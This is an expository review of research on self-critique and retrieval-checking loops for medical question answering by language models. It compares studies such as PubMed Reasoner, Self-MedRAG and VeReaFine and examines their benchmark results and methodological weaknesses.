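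The prompt printed in the paper is simpler than the method its equations describe. It returns a single score for coverage, alignment and redundancy for the whole query rather than for each term. It also contains conflicting instructions, one to use OR for interchangeable concepts and another to use only AND.

Once the query is final, the model screens the titles and abstracts of up to 20 articles. It reads the remaining articles in batches of five, extracts passages and keeps those that directly address the question. After each batch, it judges whether the evidence is sufficient. With GPT-4o, the first five articles were enough for 65.8% of PubMedQA questions. The model then summarises the evidence and writes an answer with citations. The system cannot return to the query if the answer lacks evidence, a limitation noted in the paper.

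### Did the queries improve?

To measure query quality, Zhang and colleagues compared the MeSH terms in the final query with the reference terms attached to each PubMedQA question:

recall = reference terms in the query ÷ all reference terms

precision = reference terms in the query ÷ all terms in the query

With GPT-4o, recall rose from 0.705 to 0.853, while precision stayed at 0.987. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, recall rose from 0.685 to 0.803 and precision from 0.942 to 0.983. The comparison system that searches again for unsupported claims reached a recall of 0.793 with GPT-4o.

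A query can have high recall and still be poor, because recall gives every term equal weight. One question was whether blood viscosity or shear stress is associated with delayed widening of an artery. The refined query contained seven of the ten reference terms, including "Humans", "Male", "Female" and "Middle Aged", but left out "Blood Viscosity" and "Stress, Mechanical", the two concepts the question was about.

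High recall is also unusually valuable on PubMedQA, because a query that closely matches the reference terms is well suited to finding the article behind the question, including its conclusion. The paper describes a limit on publication dates but no step that removes the original article from the results.

Zhang and colleagues ablated the query critic and the evidence filter in the Gemini version. The last column of the table gives the share of answers citing at least one finding that passed the system's own checks for relevance and coverage.

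| Version | PubMedQA accuracy | Answers citing accepted evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 75.64% | – |
| Plain RAG | 72.30% | – |
| PubMed Reasoner without the query critic | 75.60% | 64.46% |
| PubMed Reasoner without the evidence filter | 77.24% | – |
| Full PubMed Reasoner | 77.26% | 82.64% |

Removing the query critic lowered accuracy by 1.66 percentage points and the share of answers with accepted evidence by 18.18 points. The drop in accuracy amounts to about eight answers on a 500-question test, so the effect on evidence is much clearer. Without the critic, the system was no more accurate than Gemini alone, so its small advantage over Gemini depended on better queries.

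Removing the evidence filter changed accuracy by only 0.02 points, but the filter did affect the quality of the explanations, which GPT-4.1 graded from 1 to 5. With the filter, scores rose from 3.42 to 3.55 for sound reasoning and from 3.44 to 3.57 for clinical relevance, but fell from 3.55 to 3.43 for grounding in evidence. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to a wider range of evidence, which is odd because the filter discards passages. The grades are only a rough guide. In a check on 39 questions, the AI judge's preferences agreed only moderately with those of three human experts (Cohen's kappa 0.448, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

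An evidence filter may fail because the model is bad at filtering. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same type of task without special training. About 70% of the passages it kept were relevant, but it kept only 32% of the relevant passages available.

### When the query critic makes things worse

Rewriting a query can also leave it with no results. Zhang and colleagues analysed questions that the GPT-4o version answered incorrectly and found that in 54.1% of cases the search had returned no articles, usually because the refinement had added a term. For a question about mood stabilisers and a protein called REST, the query joined nine terms with AND, including the name of another gene, and returned nothing. The program stores its earlier queries, so it could fall back on a broader one, but the published algorithm keeps the latest.

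In another 29.3% of the errors, the query lacked an important concept. The remaining 16.6% came mostly from technical faults such as timeouts. If these proportions hold for all the errors, technical faults affected about 3.6% of all questions, more than the 3.12-point gap between the full system and GPT-4o alone.

The method also needs a capable model. PubMed Reasoner lowered PubMedQA accuracy from 68.08% to 67.24% with Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-1.5B, but raised it from 74.89% to 76.42% with the 72-billion-parameter version.

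### How retrieval can lower accuracy

Plain RAG did worse than no retrieval in the same experiments. GPT-4o scored 75.20% on PubMedQA without retrieval and 73.28% with one PubMed search. The 75.20% comes from a public leaderboard, so a difference in prompts could explain part of the gap. Gemini lost 3.34 points with plain RAG. When the team gave Gemini the abstracts of 20 articles instead of selected passages, its accuracy fell to 67.20%, more than eight points below its score without search.

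The expert evaluation by Kim and colleagues helps explain such losses. It used 100 questions that patients had sent to an online consultation service and 100 exam-style cases. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered each question with and without retrieval. MedCPT retrieved 16 passages per question from PubMed, Wikipedia, medical textbooks, clinical guidelines and StatPearls, a collection of review articles for clinicians. Eighteen medical experts made more than 80,000 judgements about the passages and the answers.

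A passage counted as relevant if it at least partly supported one of the statements that a correct answer must contain. This standard is strict, since a passage on the right disease can still fail it. Overall, 22% of the passages were relevant (28% for patients' questions and 15% for exam cases). For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. Together, the passages supported only 33% of the required statements.

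The models then made poor use of the passages they had. GPT-4o cited an average of 1.8 relevant and 2.6 irrelevant passages per answer, and used 49% of the relevant passages available. Llama-3.1-8B used only 28% of them. It also listed many references that were not among the passages, and the team could not find 77% of those references online.

With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual errors fell from 68% to 62%. That is a difference of 12 answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately on factual accuracy, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The share of individual statements that were correct fell by 1.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama-3.1-8B.

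Some of the errors came directly from the search results:

- Asked whether poison ivy is contagious, Llama-3.1-8B described the comic-book character, because the search had found pages about her.
- Asked how long this year's flu usually lasts, both models gave the length of the flu season and not the length of the illness.
- GPT-4o had correctly treated a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL as normal, but called it abnormal after reading a passage with an upper limit of 25 that did not apply to the case.

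A query written from a draft would probably have avoided the first two errors, since even a brief draft would mention a rash or a fever. It might not have prevented the third, because the passage was about the right hormone.

When a retrieved passage supported a required statement and GPT-4o cited it, retrieval helped. Coverage of these statements in its answers rose from 68.2% without retrieval to 71.7% with it. Coverage of statements that no passage supported fell from 64.2% to 62.1%. The passages seem to have led the model to leave out things it would otherwise have included.

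Kim and colleagues then combined queries written from the draft with their trained relevance filter. GPT-4o gained 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA, a harder specialist test, but nothing on three tests where it already scored above 86%. Llama-3.1-8B gained up to 12 points. These gains probably overstate the benefit a little, because they are the best results from six settings for the number of passages, compared on the test questions themselves. Replacing MedCPT with BM25 or a newer dense retriever brought no consistent improvement.

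### Why a guideline benchmark found a large benefit

Vollmer and colleagues got a much more favourable result. They wrote 50 questions from the German guideline on mouth cancer and gave them to five models, including GPT-5, with and without passages from that guideline. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each answer with a reference answer from the guideline and flagged hallucinations, defined as invented details or claims that contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge. It flagged them in 42% of answers written without the passages and 4% of those written with them. For GPT-5, the rate fell from 28% to 4%.

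Accuracy improved less evenly, with an average gain of 0.64 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Mistral Small 3.2 gained 0.94, while GPT-5's gain of 0.30 was not statistically significant. The answers with retrieval were also much shorter, averaging 264 words compared with 484, which leaves less room for mistakes. But the reduction in hallucination remained after the team adjusted for length.

The search task was far easier than the one Kim and colleagues set.

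| | Kim and colleagues | Vollmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Documents searched | Millions of articles and web pages, textbooks, guidelines | One guideline of 156 pages |
| Questions | 100 from patients, 100 exam-style cases | 50 written from the guideline |
| Passages per question | 16 | 5 |
| Success of the search | Passages supported 33% of required statements | Search found 92% of the reference sections |
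| Effect on answers | GPT-4o: error-free answers fell from 68% to 62% | GPT-5: hallucination fell from 28% to 4% |

The questions, documents and reference answers in the guideline benchmark all came from the same text. Many questions concerned details such as the official strength of a recommendation, which a model can hardly work out without the guideline. The benchmark therefore shows what retrieval can do when the right document is at hand, but gives little evidence of how often a broad search will find it. A smaller test with 20 questions on a second guideline, about jawbone damage caused by certain drugs, showed a similar reduction, from 40% to 4%.

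The hallucination rates also depend heavily on who judges the answers and how. In an earlier round, human experts found hallucinations in 1.3% of Mistral's answers without retrieval, while the AI judge found them in 36%. When experts later rescored answers from the main comparison, they found an overall hallucination rate of 16.5%, close to the judge's 18.2%. But by then they could tell with 98.5% accuracy which answers had used the guideline, even with the citations removed, so their agreement with the judge is not independent confirmation.

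For a critique loop, the choice of documents may matter as much as the wording of the queries. A critic with the right guideline can reasonably flag a recommendation that does not appear in it. But in the broad search that Kim and colleagues tested, the retrieved passages did not support two-thirds of the statements that belong in a correct answer. A critic that treated missing support as a sign of error would flag much of a correct draft.

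## Critique from the model's own knowledge, without retrieval

Without retrieval, a model critiquing a draft has only the question, the draft and what it learned in training. It can still catch a calculation error, a case detail missing from the draft, or a conclusion that does not follow from the reasoning. But if the model never learned that cisplatin can damage hearing, rereading the draft will not supply that fact. Self-critique raises accuracy only if the model corrects more answers than it makes wrong.

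### Fixed and spoiled answers

Let a be the share of drafts that are correct, f the share of wrong drafts that the revision fixes, and b the share of correct drafts that it spoils. Wrong drafts make up 1 − a of the total, so revision adds (1 − a)f to the accuracy and takes away ab:

new accuracy = a + (1 − a)f − ab

Accuracy rises only if (1 − a)f is greater than ab, which means

b < f(1 − a) ÷ a

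The table applies this to two models that each fix 30% of their errors.

| Draft accuracy | Gain if nothing is spoiled | Spoil rate that cancels the gain | New accuracy if b = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 points | 20% | 69% |
| 90% | 3 points | 3.3% | 88.5% |

Revision can make almost one in five of the weaker model's correct answers wrong and still improve its overall accuracy. For the stronger model, the limit is only one in 30, because it has few errors to fix and many correct answers to lose.

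Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, measured how often 11 models fixed their wrong answers and how often they spoiled their correct ones. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, GPT-4 Turbo fixed 49.6% of its errors, the highest rate of any model. Yet its accuracy fell from 84.3% to 82.3%, because it also spoiled 11.6% of its correct answers, and any rate above 9.2% would have outweighed the fixes. Alibaba's Qwen-Max fixed 11.6% of its errors but spoiled only 0.8% of its correct answers, and its accuracy rose from 83.8% to 85.0%.

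Changes to the prompt's wording tend to move the share of errors fixed and the share of correct answers spoiled in the same direction. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Llama-3-8B scored 71.0% at first and 78.1% when asked the question again. A prompt that urged the model to find mistakes fixed slightly more errors (47.9% instead of 44.9%) but spoiled far more correct answers (22.3% instead of 8.3%). Those rates imply an accuracy of about 69%, below the initial 71.0%.

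Strong models may also fix a smaller share of their errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three models their own wrong answers to harder GSM8K problems. DeepSeek-Chat (94% draft accuracy) fixed 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 (66%) fixed 26.8% and Claude 3 Haiku (70%) fixed 29.1%. Li suggests that strong models' errors are deeper and come from how they understand the problem, while weaker models make more calculation mistakes.

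The evidence for this is thin. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so its rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 35%. Each model also classified its own mistakes. The experiment left out correct drafts, so it gives no spoil rates.

### GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on three medical tests

Zhan and colleagues tested unaided self-critique by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on medical questions. When a model judged its answer unsatisfactory, it revised the answer and reviewed the new version, for up to ten rounds.

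The paper reports accuracy in percentages. The fifth column of the table converts the changes to numbers of questions.

| Model | Test | Draft | After review | Change in correct answers | Exceeds chance only if at most this many answers switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | MedQA (1,273) | 87.80% | 88.80% | +13 | 43 |
| GPT-4o-mini | MedQA | 74.80% | 76.00% | +15 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | HeadQA (244) | 91.39% | 90.57% | −2 | – |
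| GPT-4o-mini | HeadQA | 79.10% | 79.10% | 0 | – |
| GPT-4o | PubMedQA (500) | 70.80% | 69.00% | −9 | 21 |
| GPT-4o-mini | PubMedQA | 71.60% | 69.60% | −10 | 26 |

The last column comes from a test that assumes each of the n answers that switched between right and wrong was equally likely to switch in either direction. The difference between the number of fixed and spoiled answers would then have a standard deviation of √n, and it would be significant at the 5% level only if it reached 1.96 × √n. GPT-4o's gain of 13 on MedQA would be significant if the model had fixed 28 answers and spoiled 15, but not if it had fixed 40 and spoiled 27.

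Zhan and colleagues do not report how many answers switched, so the changes on MedQA and PubMedQA may or may not exceed chance. The loss of two answers on HeadQA is too small to exceed chance, however many switched. Across all 2,017 questions, GPT-4o had a net gain of two correct answers and GPT-4o-mini had a net gain of five.

GPT-4o accepted more than 85% of its drafts on each test at the first review. On PubMedQA, it therefore rejected fewer than 75 answers, although 146 were wrong. Even if every rejected answer was wrong, the first review missed about half of the errors.

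PubMedQA also had the most room for improvement, but accuracy on it fell. Zhan and colleagues suggest that errors on this test come from misreading the abstract, which self-review does not easily correct. They also suspect that the model often uses the review to justify its first interpretation instead of challenging it.

Further rounds did not help much. Accuracy usually levelled off after a few, and GPT-4o-mini's score on MedQA fluctuated without steadily improving. The experiment did not include a comparison with self-consistency, although each question took at least two calls and could take 11.

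### The dispute over self-correction

These results fit the older and more general finding of *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which examined the large gains in reasoning that early papers on self-correction had reported. In some of those papers' experiments, the program checked each answer against the correct one and stopped the loop as soon as they matched, so the model could never change a correct answer to a wrong one. This sets b to zero in the formula, so even random guesses at the remaining options would raise the score.

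Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without this help. CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Model | Test | Draft | Stopped at the correct answer | One round, no help | Two rounds, no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
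| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

The prompt and the test probably both contributed to GPT-3.5's large drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA. Many of the test's wrong options are loosely related to the question, and asking the model to look for problems can push it towards one of them. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per test, so its drop from 95.5% to 91.5% amounts to eight answers. None of the three review prompts the team tried on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 raised accuracy.

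Huang and colleagues also objected that some earlier revision loops had started from a poor prompt. In a writing task with a list of required words, the review prompt explained the task better than the first prompt did. When they put the full instructions into the first prompt, the draft scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

Other methods used more model calls than the baseline. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated GSM8K problems over two rounds, they produced nine responses to each problem and scored 83.0%. A vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

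An early reply, *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024), argues that self-correction works if the prompt is unbiased and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, is zero. It covers four models and six datasets and gives no error bars. These conditions cannot fully explain when self-correction works, because Huang and colleagues had already found that accuracy fell after self-correction in GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 at zero temperature, with a prompt stating that the answer could be correct or incorrect.

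In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and found that the benefit of self-correction depends on how easily a model can check its answer. One task was to find values that make a logical formula true, which is hard to do but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% on this task without changing any correct answer to a wrong one. On a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong.

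Clinical questions seldom allow such an easy check. To judge whether a rash is a drug reaction, the model needs much the same knowledge it needed to write the draft. Of these tests, the one most like a medical exam is a multiple-choice set from Humanity's Last Exam, which requires expert knowledge. When Gemini 2.5 Pro revised its answers to this set, it changed 27% of the correct ones to wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 35.4%, because it had so many wrong answers to fix.

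Stav and colleagues did not compare their loop with a vote that used the same number of calls, so this part of the earlier criticism still applies.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models on GSM8K and on tests of reading comprehension and causal reasoning. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. The largest gain on GSM8K came from Llama-3.1-8B, which initially got only 230 of 1,319 problems right in this set-up. Revision fixed 381 errors and spoiled 44 correct answers. Accuracy would have risen even if revision had spoiled all 230.

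### Models that already reason before answering

Reasoning models often review their work before answering. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied this in eight models on five mathematics tests. They used another language model to mark each candidate answer in the reasoning, then compared each one with the next.

More than 90% of the time, the further reasoning only confirmed the earlier answer. For most models, it corrected a wrong answer in less than 2% of cases. Most of the models' accuracy came from the first answer they reached. The extra reasoning raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points and used between 17% and 48% of all tokens.

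A separate review after such reasoning has mixed results. In Zhang's experiments, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus first answered 1,220 of 1,319 GSM8K problems correctly, close to the 90% model in the first table. The review fixed 27 of its 99 errors but spoiled 31 correct answers, a net loss of four. The spoil rate was 2.5%, just above the break-even limit of 2.2%. About half of the model's drafts hit a cap of 1,024 reasoning tokens, so the result might differ with a higher cap. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, another reasoning model, gained 6.5 points on the same test.

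Stav and colleagues tested a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model in these experiments. Its accuracy on their multiple-choice reasoning questions rose from 84.0% to 85.1%, but the difference was not statistically significant. It fixed 25% of its errors and changed 3.5% of its correct answers to wrong ones. None of these studies tested a reasoning model from 2026 on clinical questions.

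In *m1*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Qwen2.5 to reason about medical problems. Accuracy improved with longer reasoning up to about 4,000 tokens. When a model was about to stop early, the program replaced its stop marker with the word "Wait" to make it continue. This trick often leads a model to find its mistakes in mathematics, but in medicine it brought little benefit and made some correct answers wrong. After analyzing individual cases, the team concluded that the main obstacle was missing medical knowledge.

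"Wait" is much more effective when the model has the knowledge but does not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) found that models often corrected an error in someone else's text but not the same error in their own output. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), this "blind spot" averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, and adding "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4 was 41.4%.

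This is one reason to present a draft as someone else's work, as AMIE's critique prompts do. This label may help a critic notice an error, but it cannot add medical knowledge.

### A medical loop that scores its own knowledge

The main early success in medicine came from a loop with more structure than a request to check the answer. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models via Self-Reflection*, had the model write down background knowledge before it answered. Their procedure has three parts:

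1. The model writes background knowledge about the question, and a scorer rates how factual it is. If the rating is below a threshold, the model receives the score and rewrites the text.
2. The model answers from this text. A second scorer rates how consistent the answer is with the text, and a low score leads to another revision.
3. A third scorer measures how closely the answer relates to the question. If the match is poor, the whole procedure starts again.

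The factuality score is the logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to the whole background text k, given the question Q and a few worked examples D:

F(k) = log P(k | D, Q)

This score measures the probability the model assigns to the text, which is only loosely related to whether the text is true, so a widespread medical myth could score well. A support score depends instead on retrieved documents. As printed, the formula also gives longer texts lower scores, because each extra token lowers the probability.

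Ji and colleagues tested the loop with ChatGPT and three 7-billion-parameter models on five sets of medical questions. A separate medical language model scored each answer 1 if it agreed with the reference text, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it contradicted the text. On PubMedQA, ChatGPT's average score rose from 0.585 to 0.682, and the open model Vicuna-7B's rose from 0.468 to 0.638.

Human raters recruited online found much smaller improvements. The share of sentences that contradicted the sources or they could not verify fell from 8.06% to 6.33% for ChatGPT and from 8.69% to 7.38% for Vicuna.

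In one published example, the question is whether carbon dioxide in the breath of very small newborns reflects carbon dioxide in their blood. Vicuna's direct answer was that the breath measurement may be unreliable. With the loop, Vicuna correctly reported a positive correlation but left out the reference answer's restriction to readings between 30 and 50 mmHg.

An ablation suggests that the scoring and rewriting mattered. When ChatGPT wrote background knowledge once and answered from it without these steps, its agreement score was 0.518, lower than when it answered directly. Telling the model what to improve also helped. A general instruction to refine the text gave a score of 0.552, compared with 0.682 for the full loop.

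The loop is only partly unaided self-critique, because separate models supply the second and third scores. The consistency scorer was also one of the evaluation measures, so improvement on that measure partly reflects its use in the loop. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, when models had more room for improvement.

### Models that review each other

Using several different models is another way to add a signal without retrieval. In *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other*, Zhan, Zhou and Zhang (2026) had up to five models answer the same question independently. Each model then rated every model's reasoning, including its own, from 0 to 5, and the program returned the answer with the highest combined rating. The method selects among the models' answers without revising them.

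The five models were DeepSeek-LLM-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and GPT-oss-20B. The best group for peer review included all of them except Qwen.

| Method | HeadQA | MedQA | PubMedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B alone | 83.6% | 79.0% | 70.6% | 77.7% |
| Majority vote, best group | 84.4% | 78.3% | 73.6% | 78.8% |
| Majority vote, all five models | 81.2% | 71.9% | 73.2% | 75.4% |
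| Peer review, best group | 85.7% | 82.7% | 77.6% | 82.0% |
| Peer review, all five models | 85.3% | 81.7% | 77.4% | 81.4% |

The best group's gain over the best single model is clearest on MedQA, where the group answered 47 more questions correctly. The 95% confidence intervals on MedQA are 76.8% to 81.2% for GPT-oss-20B and 80.6% to 84.8% for the best group. The gain is only five questions on HeadQA. It is 11 on PubMedQA, because Llama alone scored 75.4% there.

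The researchers tried all 26 possible groups of models on the test questions and reported the best, which slightly favours the method. The result for all five models does not have this bias and is still well above GPT-oss-20B's average. A majority vote among the same five is below that average, because the weaker models can outvote the stronger ones.

Self-review did not seem to distort the ratings much. Excluding each model's rating of its own work changed the best group's average from 82.0% to 82.1%. Three different rating prompts also gave similar results on MedQA.

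The ratings were generous, though. A score of 3 means a correct answer with minor flaws, yet DeepSeek-LLM-7B averaged 3.2 while answering only 44% of questions correctly. The models' average ratings closely tracked their accuracy (r = 0.91), but with only five models, this mainly shows that the reviewers could distinguish strong models from weak ones, not how often they caught individual wrong answers. About 15% of questions ended in a tie, which the program settled by taking the answer that came first in a fixed order.

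With five models, peer review also takes 30 calls per question, five to answer and 25 to review, while the majority vote takes five. A fairer comparison would have sampled 30 answers to each question from GPT-oss-20B and taken the most common one, but the team did not run it.

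## Checking the draft against retrieved evidence

A critic with retrieved documents can catch errors that come from missing knowledge. To do this, many systems split the draft into claims, find passages for each claim, judge whether the passages support it, and combine the judgments into a support score.

### Splitting the draft into claims

Sentences are the easiest unit to check because a simple program can find where they begin and end, but a single verdict cannot describe a sentence that names the right drug and the wrong dose. Many systems therefore use a language model to rewrite the draft as atomic claims, which each state one fact. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built mainly for questions about cancer treatment. Its example of an atomic claim is that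 trastuzumab is indicated for HER2-positive breast cancer, and a typical answer contained seven such claims.

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences with atomic claims as units for checking. The system uses Llama 3.1 70B to check summaries of hospital stays against the patient's own notes. The same texts produced 2.2 times as many atomic claims as sentences. In summaries written by doctors, 19.8% of the sentences could not be checked, mostly because they were incomplete or vague. Only 0.4% of the atomic claims had such problems.

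Splitting text into separate claims can also introduce errors. One summary listed several tests, including a chest X-ray, CT scans and a heart ultrasound, and reported that they showed no infection in the heart or around the eye. The model turned part of this into the claim that the heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eye. A critic would be right to reject that claim, but the summary's author probably never meant it.

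### Finding passages and judging the claim

The program can check every claim against the passages it retrieved for the question, or it can run a new search for each claim. Vladika and colleagues tried both and found that the critic raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer errors with new searches. In VeriFact, the number of facts retrieved from the patient's notes mattered more than any other setting. The best versions used 50 facts per claim, the most that the team's hardware allowed.

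Deciding whether a passage supports a claim is a standard task called natural language inference. The passage *entails* the claim if the claim must be true whenever the passage is. It *contradicts* the claim if they cannot both be true, and it is *neutral* if it does neither.

VeriFact uses similar verdicts, and the claims in one AI-written summary of a patient with a bile duct infection received all of them. The summary mentioned his chronic lung disease, which the notes confirmed. It also attributed his breathing tube to septic shock, but according to the notes, the tube was for a procedure. It mentioned vomiting too, which did not appear in the retrieved notes. The last two claims need different responses because the critic has evidence against the reason for the tube but no evidence about the vomiting.

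### Self-MedRAG: a loop controlled by a support score

*Self-MedRAG* (Ryan, Gumilang and colleagues, 2026) uses a support score to decide whether to accept an answer or search again. BM25 and the dense retriever Contriever each search for passages, and reciprocal-rank fusion merges the two lists. A DeepSeek model then writes an answer and a rationale, and a critic compares each claim in the rationale with every passage.

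The team tested two critics. One was RoBERTa-large-MNLI, a small classifier trained for natural language inference on general English text. The other was Llama 3.1-8B, prompted to give the same kinds of verdict and a confidence score.

For a claim c and passages p₁ to p_K, the program keeps the highest entailment score:

e(c) = max over k of P(entailment | pₖ, c)

The claim counts as supported if e(c) is above 0.5. For a rationale with n claims, the support score is

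S = number of supported claims ÷ n

The program returns the answer if S is at least 0.7. Otherwise it adds the unsupported claims to the query and starts another round:

```
query   = question
history = empty list
repeat:
    passages          = search(query)
    answer, rationale = model(query, passages, history)
    unsupported       = critic(rationale, passages)
    S = 1 - (number unsupported / number of claims)
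    if S >= 0.7:
        return answer, rationale
    add query, passages, answer, rationale to history
    query = query + unsupported
```

The critique is therefore just a list of claims that failed, with no explanation of what is wrong with them.

Suppose the model correctly answers the earlier question about the man who lost some of his hearing after chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Its answer is that the drug, cisplatin, forms cross-links in DNA, and its rationale contains five claims. The claims and scores in this example are invented.

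| Claim | Highest entailment score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cisplatin is used to treat bladder cancer | 0.95 | Supported |
| Cisplatin can damage hearing | 0.92 | Supported |
| Cisplatin forms cross-links in DNA | 0.88 | Supported |
| Hearing loss from cisplatin is usually permanent | 0.31 | Unsupported |
| This patient's symptoms began a week after treatment | 0.04 | Unsupported |

The support score is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6, so the program adds the last two claims to the query and searches again. If the new search finds a passage about permanent hearing loss and the model repeats its rationale, the score rises to 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 and the program returns the answer. The answer was already correct before the second round, which only found support for a side remark.

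The claim about the patient's symptoms fails both times because no textbook describes this patient. Vladika and colleagues avoid this problem by letting their critic check claims against the question as well as the documents.

The scoring rule has other weaknesses. It gives every claim the same weight, so a five-claim rationale can pass with one unsupported claim, even if that claim states the dose. It also treats contradicted claims the same as claims that no passage mentions. Because the program keeps only the highest entailment score, one passage that seems to agree with a claim outweighs any number that contradict it. The critic checks claims against one passage at a time, so it may reject a claim that follows only from two passages together.

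### How reliable are Self-MedRAG's gains?

| Version | PubMedQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| One search, MedCPT | 65.97% | 39.90% |
| One search, BM25 | 66.80% | 41.74% |
| One search, Contriever | 67.90% | 43.30% |
| One search, BM25 and Contriever combined | 69.10% | 80.00% |
| Loop with Llama 3.1-8B as critic | 78.76% | 82.90% |
| Loop with RoBERTa as critic | 79.82% | 83.30% |

The loop with the RoBERTa critic scored 10.7 points higher on PubMedQA and 3.3 points higher on MedQA than one combined search, but the experiment has several problems.

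The MedQA scores for single retrievers are surprisingly low, near 40%. Combining BM25 and Contriever almost doubled accuracy on MedQA but added only 1.2 points on PubMedQA. Ryan and colleagues credit the wider range of evidence. But GPT-3.5, a much older model, scored about 65% on MedQA without retrieval in the i-MedRAG experiments, so the low scores more likely come from a difference in the prompts or in how the program read the answers. The paper does not give DeepSeek's score without retrieval, which would help settle this.

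The results by round do not match the final table either. After two rounds, accuracy was 86.1% on MedQA and 83.3% on PubMedQA, both higher than the final figures. A third round slightly lowered accuracy on MedQA but left it about the same on PubMedQA, so the third round cannot explain why the final PubMedQA figure is lower.

The source of the PubMedQA questions is also unclear. Ryan and colleagues report using the test's artificial subset and removing questions with the answer "maybe". Yet according to Jin and colleagues, the artificial subset has no "maybe" answers, and 92.8% of its answers are "yes". On that subset, a program that always answered "yes" would beat the loop by 13 points. If the questions came from the expert-labelled set instead, about 62% of those left after removing "maybe" would have the answer "yes". Either way, the score can't be compared with results on the standard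 three-answer test.

The two tests contributed 1,000 questions in total. If each contributed half, the MedQA gain would be about 17 questions, and the two critics would differ by only two questions. The PubMedQA gain would be about 50 questions, which is too large to be due to chance.

Even if the gain is real, it may come from the extra searches and attempts the loop allows rather than from the critique. Two very different critics produced almost the same accuracy, and Ryan and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to repetition. A useful control would send back the same number of answers for another round, but choose them at random. Ryan and colleagues also conclude that the loop reduces unsupported claims, but they report only accuracy and F1, not support scores before and after revision.

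The RoBERTa classifier may also be a poor judge of medical text. In Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, four classifiers compared evidence written by language models with trusted reference evidence. The share of cases in which they found entailment varied widely:

| Classifier | Entailment found |
|---|---|
| BioLinkBERT, trained on medical inference | 67.2% |
| PubMedBERT, trained on general and medical inference | 51.7% |
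| DeBERTa, general | 24.5% |
| RoBERTa-large-MNLI | 7.6% |

These figures do not show which classifier was right. When one classifier finds entailment almost nine times as often as another, a support score of 0.7 does not mean the same thing for both, so a threshold chosen for one critic cannot be assumed to work for another.

### VeReaFine: checking the passages before writing

Self-MedRAG gives the model all the retrieved passages and checks them only against the finished rationale. *VeReaFine* (Phasook, Pitijaroonpong and colleagues, 2025) checks the passages before the model answers. Its critic, the medical reasoning model MedReason-8B, reads ten passages and keeps those relevant to the question. If they are not enough for an answer, the critic writes a new query for the missing evidence, for up to three rounds.

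A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, then writes a draft from the passages that remain. The critic labels each claim in the draft as supported or unsupported. If any are unsupported, Qwen revises the draft once, using the same passages.

This order keeps irrelevant passages away from the model that writes the answer. But the same critic later checks the draft against the passages it kept. If it discarded a useful passage, it may flag a correct claim because that passage is missing, and if it kept a misleading one, it will probably pass a false claim based on it.

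The team tested VeReaFine on 500 open questions that experts wrote for a shared task, a competition in which research groups take the same hidden test. They measured recall, the share of the reference answer that a system's answer covered, and reported the 75th percentile. On short answers, Qwen alone scored 0.168 and VeReaFine scored 0.269. On questions that ask why a given answer is wrong, Qwen alone scored 0.358 and VeReaFine scored 0.559, slightly above the 0.539 of a medical model with 32 billion parameters.

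The competition allowed only three submissions, so Phasook and colleagues could not include plain RAG with Qwen. Their comparison therefore cannot separate the benefit of the critic from that of the retrieved documents.

They also argue that a round of checking cannot lower an answer's overall factuality if the critic's corrections do no harm on balance. By setting that condition, they assume most of what an experiment would need to show.

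### Support, silence and truth

A support score measures agreement with the retrieved documents, which may be wrong. An outdated guideline can fully support an outdated treatment. Chung and colleagues point out that patient records contain misdiagnoses and old information that staff have copied forward, and VeriFact treats all of it as true.

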